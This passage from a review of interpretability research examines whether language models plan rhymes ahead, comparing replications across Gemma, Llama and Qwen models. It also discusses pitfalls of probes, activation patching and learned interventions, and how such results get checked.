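They added this vector at a single token in a single layer. Given the first line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma 2 9B continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick" without steering. With steering towards rhymes in "-ain", it ended the line with "sun and rain" instead. Adding the vector at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models, and most then produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the original rhyme without steering.

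To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues gave the model only the second line, without its last word, and asked the model to complete it. Nothing in "And stood for years, enduring every" shows that it is part of a poem. If the model still tends to write a word that rhymes with "brick", the line itself must favour that rhyme. All 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. For lines written under steering, they produced the new rhyme about as often. Maar and colleagues conclude that even models with 1 billion parameters plan their rhymes.

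This seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen, who tested some of the same Qwen-3 models, but the two tests have different standards. Maar and colleagues' test measures only whether a line favours its rhyme more than chance, and a model can pass it by preparing the last two or three words. For example, "sun and" strongly suggests "rain", whatever comes before, so a model that retrieves the rhyme late in the line could easily pass.

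In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually influence word choice only near the end of the second line. In four couplets, copying the output of these heads from a steered run into an unsteered one recovered 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the choice between the two endings. Both studies therefore support backward planning over the last few words more than over a whole line.

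Steering at the last word of the first line is also weak evidence that the model has chosen anything by then, because that word determines which rhymes are correct. If researchers change the model's representation of "brick" to resemble that of a word ending in "-ain", even a model that improvises will get the wrong sound from that word when it needs a rhyme. The line break is a better place to test because it has no sound of its own. If changing the representation there changes the rhyme, the model must have copied the information to the line break and used it from there.

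### Why Gemma and Llama differ at the line break

Steering at the line break had a strong effect in only two of the model sizes that Maar and colleagues tested, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. It worked in both the base and chatbot versions, though somewhat less well than steering at the last word.

Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Gemma 2 9B is informative because they are about the same size. Using sparse autoencoders, Maar and colleagues found a feature in each model that is active on words that rhyme with "night". In Gemma, this feature is also active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second line, when the rhyme is complete. In Llama, the matching feature is no more active at the line break after "night" than after a word with a different sound. Llama therefore seems to keep information about the rhyme at the last word, while Gemma also copies it to the line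 break. This explains why steering at the line break works in Gemma and not in Llama, though it doesn't explain why training led them to different solutions.

Even in the Gemma models, the line break is not essential for planning. Maar and colleagues blocked later tokens in Gemma 3 27B from attending to the last word, the line break or both. The model still planned well when only one was blocked, but failed when both were.

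The plan in Gemma is also less specific than the one in Haiku, consisting mainly of a sound, whereas Haiku had features for the words "rabbit" and "habit". Maar and colleagues tried to make the Gemma models end a line with "night" rather than "light", or the reverse, but they could change the probability of the word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that planning for a particular word may need a larger model.

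### Where a rhyme can be read and where it is used

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, May 2026) checked separately where a probe can read the coming rhyme and where the model uses it. The paper tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

In the largest model of each family, probes predicted the rhyme much better from the line break than from the first word of the next line. In the Gemma family, this accuracy advantage grew steadily with size, from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. The researchers point out that the probe result alone is weak evidence of planning. The line break comes right after the rhyming word, so it may pick up that word's sound through attention even if the model never uses that information.

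They then used activation patching, one position at a time, on pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". In a successful case, a model that was completing the first version rhymed with "fear" instead and wrote "someone would appear". The figures below show how often the rhyme switched when they patched all layers:

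| Model | Patch at last word | Patch at line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B uses the rhyme information at the line break. Probes suggest that this information is also readable there in Qwen 32B and Llama 70B, but replacing it changes almost nothing in those models.

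In Gemma 3 27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break. Patching the last word changes the rhyme in the early layers but stops working around layer 30, where patching the line break starts to work. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 transfer most of this information. Replacing only what these heads carry from the last word to the line break switched the rhyme in 57% of completions, compared with 63% for replacing everything at the line break in the best layer. Replacing what randomly chosen heads carry had no effect. These figures come from only five pairs of lines with 20 completions each, but steering with vectors based on many more lines gave consistent results.

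Differences in tokenization alone do not explain the result. A comma and a line break are two tokens in Gemma but one in Qwen and Llama. The smaller Gemma 3 models split the text in the same way as the largest one, yet patching their line break has no effect.

### Jacopin's stress test

The smallest models offer the least support for the original claim. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) tested Gemma 2 2B on the carrot couplet, and the model ended its line with "a crunchy habit". Suppressing the features for "habit" did not change the words before it, and the paper's working hypothesis is that this model improvises.

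Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, ran a much larger test in September 2026, on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and six openly available cross-layer transcoders. Jacopin divides the Haiku result into three claims:

- The intervention works at only one position.
- That position is the line break.
- Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

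The first claim held up, but the result is weak evidence about planning. Jacopin used four-line poems that stop just before the last rhyme, suppressed the features for the expected rhyme and added one for a different rhyme. The change had a detectable effect at some position in 247 of 444 combinations of poem and new rhyme. In all 247, the most effective position was the final token of the prompt, right before the rhyme word. Randomly chosen features also had their largest effects there, because a change at that point acts directly on the next word. But the rhyme features had much larger effects. In the best setups with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, they raised the new word's probability to 0.48 and 0.85, while no random feature raised the probability of its own favoured word above 0.003.

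Jacopin found no support for the other two claims. Features related to the coming rhyme were no more common at the line break than elsewhere, and changing the line break did not affect the rhyme.

A prompt that stops just before the rhyme leaves the model nothing to plan, so Jacopin also let the models write the whole last line and intervened at the line break before it. In Gemma 2 2B, the added word was "around", and it became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ends with the poem's original rhyme. Among lines that did not contain "around", steering reduced the number with the new rhyme from 17 to 0. Across all lines, the number rose from 21 to 38, but that total includes lines containing "around" itself.

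All of these experiments depend on having the right features. Jacopin therefore ran a final test that used no features, with the same kind of patching as Ma and Rui. The poems in each pair differed only in the last word of the third line. Jacopin replaced all activations at the line break, in every layer, with those from the other poem. The last line switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance. The test could have detected a switch in as few as 1.4% of lines. The activations at the line break differed between the two poems, so that position held information about the preceding word that the model did not use for its rhyme.

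Jacopin calls the result a boundary condition and not a refutation, because the experiments differ from the original in several ways:

| | Lindsey and colleagues | Jacopin |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Four open models, up to 2.6 billion parameters |
| Transcoder | 30 million features | Six open ones, the largest with 2.5 million features |
| Search for features | Traced back from a rhyme the model had written | Searched for features that raise the probability of rhyming words |
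| End of the prompt | Before the second line | Just before the rhyme word, or at the line break in later tests |
| Strength of the change | Not reported | Eight strengths, from 0.5 to 100 |

The method of finding features matters most. A search for features that raise a word's probability tends to find those that make the model write the word immediately, as happened with "around", and could miss features that represent a word to be used later. The features that Jacopin suppressed were also inactive at the position where the intervention worked, so the experiment never removed an active plan, whereas the original experiment did. The patching test avoids these problems, but Jacopin ran it only on Gemma 2 2B because Llama rhymed too rarely in poems of the required form.

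### Size, missed features or a late choice

Model size is the most obvious explanation for the difference between Haiku and the open models, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Anthropic has not published Haiku's size, but Jacopin estimates that it is 100 to 1,000 times that of the models in the stress test. Planning also became stronger with size in the studies by Hanna and Ameisen and by Maar and colleagues. However, a Llama with 70 billion parameters does not use the line break, while a Gemma with 9 billion does. Planning at the line break may require some minimum size, but size alone does not guarantee it. The only open models known to use the line break are Gemma models, and nobody has identified what in their design or training is responsible.

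Missed features could explain some of the negative results, including the half of Haiku's poems in which Lindsey and colleagues found no planned word. They don't explain the open models' results well, because patching doesn't depend on features and still finds no sign of planning at the line break in most of these models. But patching one position could miss a plan stored across several. The model can also still get the rhyme from the last word of the first line when researchers replace the activations at the line break. The null results therefore show that these models don't rely on the line break, but leave open whether they have already chosen a rhyme and stored it at other positions.

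The third possibility is that most open models choose the rhyme only at the end of the line. Jacopin considers this the simplest explanation of the results but does not claim to have shown it, because it rests on failures to find a plan. Hanna and Ameisen's circuit is more direct evidence, since it shows larger Qwen-3 models retrieving the rhyme late in the line. But a model that chose its rhyme only at the last word would not have passed Maar and colleagues' test, in which the rest of the line already favoured the rhyme. The best overall explanation is that these models look up the required sound a few words before the end and use those words to prepare for it, which is planning over a much shorter distance than in the carrot couplet.

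The Haiku finding has therefore held up in a narrower form for language models in general. Researchers have reproduced forward planning of rhymes in many models, if planning a sound rather than a specific word counts. They have reproduced the special role of the line break in two models, and nobody has found an open model that reliably chooses a specific word at the line break and builds the whole line around it. These results don't contradict the finding for Haiku itself, and the interventions on the carrot couplet remain strong evidence that Haiku planned that line.

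### Has anyone repeated the test on a large model?

Outsiders cannot rerun the original experiment because Claude 3.5 Haiku and the transcoder are both closed. According to Jacopin, nobody outside Anthropic had checked the result from end to end as of September 2026.

Anthropic has returned to the carrot couplet with a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. They applied this method to the couplet's line break, according to Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the descriptions show Opus 4.6 planning to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers reportedly also changed the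 rhyme by editing the description and turning it back into activations.

This supports the original finding but is not an independent replication, because it comes from the same company, uses another closed model and concerns the same couplet. The couplet had been public since March 2025, so Opus 4.6 may have learned the second line in training and simply be recalling "rabbit" at the line break. The model that writes the descriptions is also a capable language model, so, as with any powerful probe, it might come up with "rabbit" on its own even if the activations encode only that a line about a carrot ended in "grab it". The reported edits are better evidence than the descriptions because they test the effect on Opus itself.

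The largest open model these studies tested, the 70-billion-parameter Llama, gave a negative result at the line break. A stronger check on a large model would use new couplets and patch the last word and the line break, separately and together. It would also use Hanna and Ameisen's test to see whether the resulting lines suit the new rhyme better than the old one.

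## How reliable the methods are, and who checks the results

Probes, features and patching have led to different accounts of how language models rhyme, and each method can produce a positive result for the wrong reason. Researchers have tested how easily this happens by applying the methods to cases where they already know the right answer, such as random labels or untrained networks.

### Probes that memorise

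A flexible probe may learn the answers itself instead of reading them from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, an early language model, which they probed for parts of speech such as noun and verb. They built a *control task* by randomly giving each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, which it kept in every sentence. ELMo cannot represent these random tags, since they were invented after its training, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

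| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger nonlinear probe predicted the random tags almost as well as the real ones. It could therefore have reached much of its 97.3% accuracy by memorising words, regardless of what ELMo represents. Shrinking the probe to ten hidden units reduced the problem and barely lowered accuracy on the real tags.

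The control can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but the gap between its accuracy on real tags and on random tags was larger for the second layer (31.4 points compared with 26.0). The first layer's small lead may only mean that words are easier to recognise there.

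*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probes need controls but objects to this control task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The best possible predictor therefore just memorises each word's tag, which makes the task unlike anything in real language.

Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a baseline in 2026, and take a large difference between a probe's performance on the real task and on the control task as a sign that the network encodes the property. This inference is too strong, because a control task detects memorisation but not answers that can be predicted from the input alone. In Gurnee and Tegmark's lists of places, no probe could predict random coordinates for names it had never seen, but spelling alone predicted the real coordinates fairly well.

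Researchers can also design a control for a shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning will make a patch succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

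### Information that a network holds but does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a probe can find information that is useless for the network's task. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version they used only past-tense sentence pairs, so tense could not help with any answer. A probe on one of these networks still told past from present tense in 82.8% of new sentences, where guessing gives 50%. The figure was 82.9% for the same kind of network trained on an equally large set with mixed tenses.

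Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead, the scores for tense fell to between 60% and 63%. These scores were still above chance, and again hardly depended on whether tense was useful.

In a second experiment, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings. Probes could detect the "c" well above chance even though it was irrelevant to the answer. They detected it less well in smaller networks, which have less room for irrelevant information.

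A probe can therefore succeed even when the network ignores the information it finds. A large language model has to predict all kinds of text, so it presumably uses tense somewhere. For such models, the question is whether they use a piece of information for the output under study. The rhyme studies found a case where a model does not. Probes could read the coming rhyme from the activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama at the line break, but replacing those activations changed almost nothing.

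### Truth and user attributes

The floor method gave opposite results for two influential claims about chatbots and language models. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported that linear probes can tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations, even on datasets the probes were not trained on. Garg computed a floor from the sequences of letters and words in each statement. This floor was near chance within most datasets, but it reached 0.97 to 0.99 on two datasets that compare numbers, because the wording of the numbers determines which statements are true. Results from probes trained and tested on these two datasets are therefore weak evidence for the claim.

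Transfer between datasets is a better test, because wording that predicts truth in one dataset rarely does so in another. A text-only predictor that Garg trained on the number comparisons scored 0.49 on statements about Spanish–English translations, which is chance. The published probes scored 0.97, closing 94% of the gap between the text-only score and a perfect one. When trained on statements about cities and tested on negated translations, the text-only predictor scored 0.50 and the probes scored 0.96 to 0.99. The activations therefore contain information about truth, or something closely tied to it, that the wording does not supply, but comparison with a text-only predictor cannot show whether the models use that information.

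The other claim, that Llama-2-Chat represents attributes of its user such as age and gender, gained no such support, because the published probes did not clearly outperform Garg's text-only predictor. That predictor scores just as high when given only the user's side of the conversation, so its high score does not come from the chatbot's replies. However, its score fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 when Garg trained it on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat. Testing the activation probes in the same way would leave more room for them to outperform the text-only predictor, and so to show that the chatbot represents its user.

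### Patches that create the effect they measure

Interventions can mislead too, especially when researchers search for the direction that works best. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that replace only the part of an activation vector h along one direction v (of length 1) with the matching part from another input, h′:

new h = h + (h′ · v − h · v) v

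A small network shows what can go wrong. It copies its input x to its output and has three hidden units, with values x, 0 and x. The output is 2 × (second unit) + (third unit). Only the third unit carries the signal, because the first has no connection to the output and the second is always 0.

Suppose the input is 1 and the patch comes from an input of 5. Patching along the direction halfway between the first and second units changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Replacing the signal itself would give the same output, but the patch did not change the third unit, which carries the signal. Instead, it used the difference between the inputs in the first unit to change the second unit, which is normally zero.

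Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and to do this it needs information about which of the two names came first. They trained a direction in one MLP so that patching it would make the model act as if the names were in the opposite order. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

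| Patch | MLP in the eighth layer | Residual stream after that layer |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches worked. In the MLP, patching the learned direction seemed to work, but most of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that has no connection to the output. Replacing the entire MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The researchers could even find a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

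Several developers of the method used to find these directions rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They showed that a genuine direction can fail one of the tests. In the small network, patching the third unit changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But the unit's direction includes a disconnected part, and patching without that part raises the output only to 1.8.

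In their reply, Wu and colleagues also pointed out that the MLP patch changed the model's actual answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of this size still matters, since several components usually contribute to one signal. In another experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction probably doesn't work for any other pair.

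The two groups agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues obtained changed answers in 4% of cases for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream, close to the original 4.2% and 74.8%. Wu and colleagues are right that removing the disconnected part is not a decisive test. But this doesn't explain why replacing the whole MLP activation failed to push the model towards the other name. That failure is better evidence that the MLP does not normally carry this information. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two signals that cancel each other out, though they find this implausible.

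An initial result that depends on a learned direction therefore needs to be compared with the effect of patching the whole component. Many interventions in the earlier sections are less exposed to this problem. The edits to Othello-GPT's board and to the taxi network's position were made in the residual stream, where no earlier component can bypass the patch. They also used directions from probes or averages instead of directions trained to change the output.

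### Maps that can fit any algorithm

A more ambitious kind of intervention tests a whole algorithm. For the sentences with two names, a researcher might propose that the model first determines the order of the names and then uses that order to choose one. The researcher trains a map that converts the activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the order. The researcher then swaps these coordinates between two sentences and converts the result back into activations. If the output changes as it should under the proposed algorithm, the researcher concludes that the model implements it.

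Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this conclusion is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Under a few assumptions, such a map exists for any algorithm and any network that solve the same task. The main assumptions are that each layer preserves all information about the input and can still lead to any output. A network can then pass the test because of computation done by the map.

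The proof does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that the map would work on new inputs. But in experiments with Pythia models, complex maps worked on new sentences. They matched the two-name algorithm to untrained models with 100% accuracy, although those models could not do the task. Small trained models gave lower scores than untrained ones. The largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a complex map fitted the model almost perfectly from the start. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only when training was complete.

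A successful intervention is therefore much stronger evidence when the map is simple than when it is complex. Li and colleagues' first edits of the Othello board used a nonlinear probe, but they are less exposed to this criticism because the probe was trained only to read the board, whereas Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to make the interventions succeed. The Othello edits also worked with one fixed vector per square.

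### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found parts of its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had tested so many locations that some matched by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. Earlier studies found that sparse autoencoders produce interpretable-looking features from untrained transformers, and that maps of which pixels matter to an image classifier can look plausible after someone randomises its weights. The paper proposes running the same analysis on B randomised copies of a network and computing

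p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies this test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks each time. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better. The third test used Gurnee and Tegmark's list of world places and a small language model, Pythia-160M. The word vectors at the model's input already gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38. The trained model's final layers scored significantly higher than the random ones, so the finding held up, but a large part of the score came from the input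 vectors.

A probe that fails this test may still be detecting real information. For example, words themselves carry much of the information that identifies their part of speech, and random layers pass it on. The test is also easy to pass, as the paper acknowledges. The probe for Leela's third move passed easily, but nobody compared it with a predictor based on simple chess rules.

Randomised networks also cannot solve what is, according to the paper, the deeper problem, that several explanations may fit the same evidence. Suppose a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two units A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that includes only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that includes only B. To tell them apart, a researcher can set A to 1 while X is 0. The network then outputs 1, but the explanation with only B predicts 0. The same experiment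 on B rules out the explanation with only A.

In large networks, researchers rarely know which interventions would separate the candidate explanations. For example, the largest Gemma model in the rhyme studies still planned its rhyme when researchers blocked access to either the last word or the line break, but not when they blocked both. A first study that found only one of these routes could have mistaken it for the whole mechanism.

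The paper recommends that researchers report uncertainty, test against random networks or similar baselines, and list the explanations they have not ruled out. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. Many first findings are arguably exploratory, which is a reason to treat them as hypotheses until someone tests them.

### Who checks the results

Released networks made most of the checks in the earlier sections possible. Li and colleagues had published the original Othello-GPT, so Nanda's team and Garg, an independent researcher, could test it. Liu and colleagues found the blurred coordinates in the released orbit network. Some re-analysis needs only released data. Garg computed floors for published language-model probes from their inputs, labels and data splits.

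Outside researchers lack this access to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Jacopin wrote a stress test of the model's rhyme planning for a reproducibility track, which invited tests of whether earlier findings generalise, which parts of the method they depend on, and whether the baselines and measures were adequate. All the experiments ran on one consumer graphics card, and the code and data are public. But the original study had not reported how strongly it changed the features, which mattered because the best strength varied from 1 to 25 across Jacopin's setups. In one setup, replacing a single feature increased the effect on the new word's probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. Peer review also improved the work, since Jacopin ran the comparison with random features after a reviewer objected that a change right before the rhyme would affect it in any case.

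NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, does not require authors to release code, according to the checklist reproduced in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. Authors must offer some reasonable way to reproduce their results, such as detailed instructions or access to a hosted model.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field still has no standard system for auditing experiments. It cites two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop shared guidelines through continuous collaborative review. They argue that developers of medical AI and autonomous systems make little use of the field's findings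 because nobody can certify them. They say less about the incentives of those who would check the research.

Two other papers from 2026 audited research directly, but neither gives a replication rate. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* examined whether ten papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims, not whether their results hold. *The Story is Not the Science* describes an automated system that reruns experiments. It often found missing software packages and code that no longer ran. In one case, an AI agent's report gave a score of 0.66 for its explanation of how a model predicts acronyms, but all three reruns gave 0.72. Because the system checked reports by AI agents as well as human work, the failure rates it found do not show how often published findings fail.

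None of these papers estimates how often published claims about the insides of neural networks hold up, or measures how incentives affect the number of replications. The *Dead Salmons* paper suggests borrowing from psychology, which responded to its replication crisis by using larger samples and registering analysis plans in advance. It also proposes that researchers share the activations they collect and use standard measures of effect size, so later studies can combine results.
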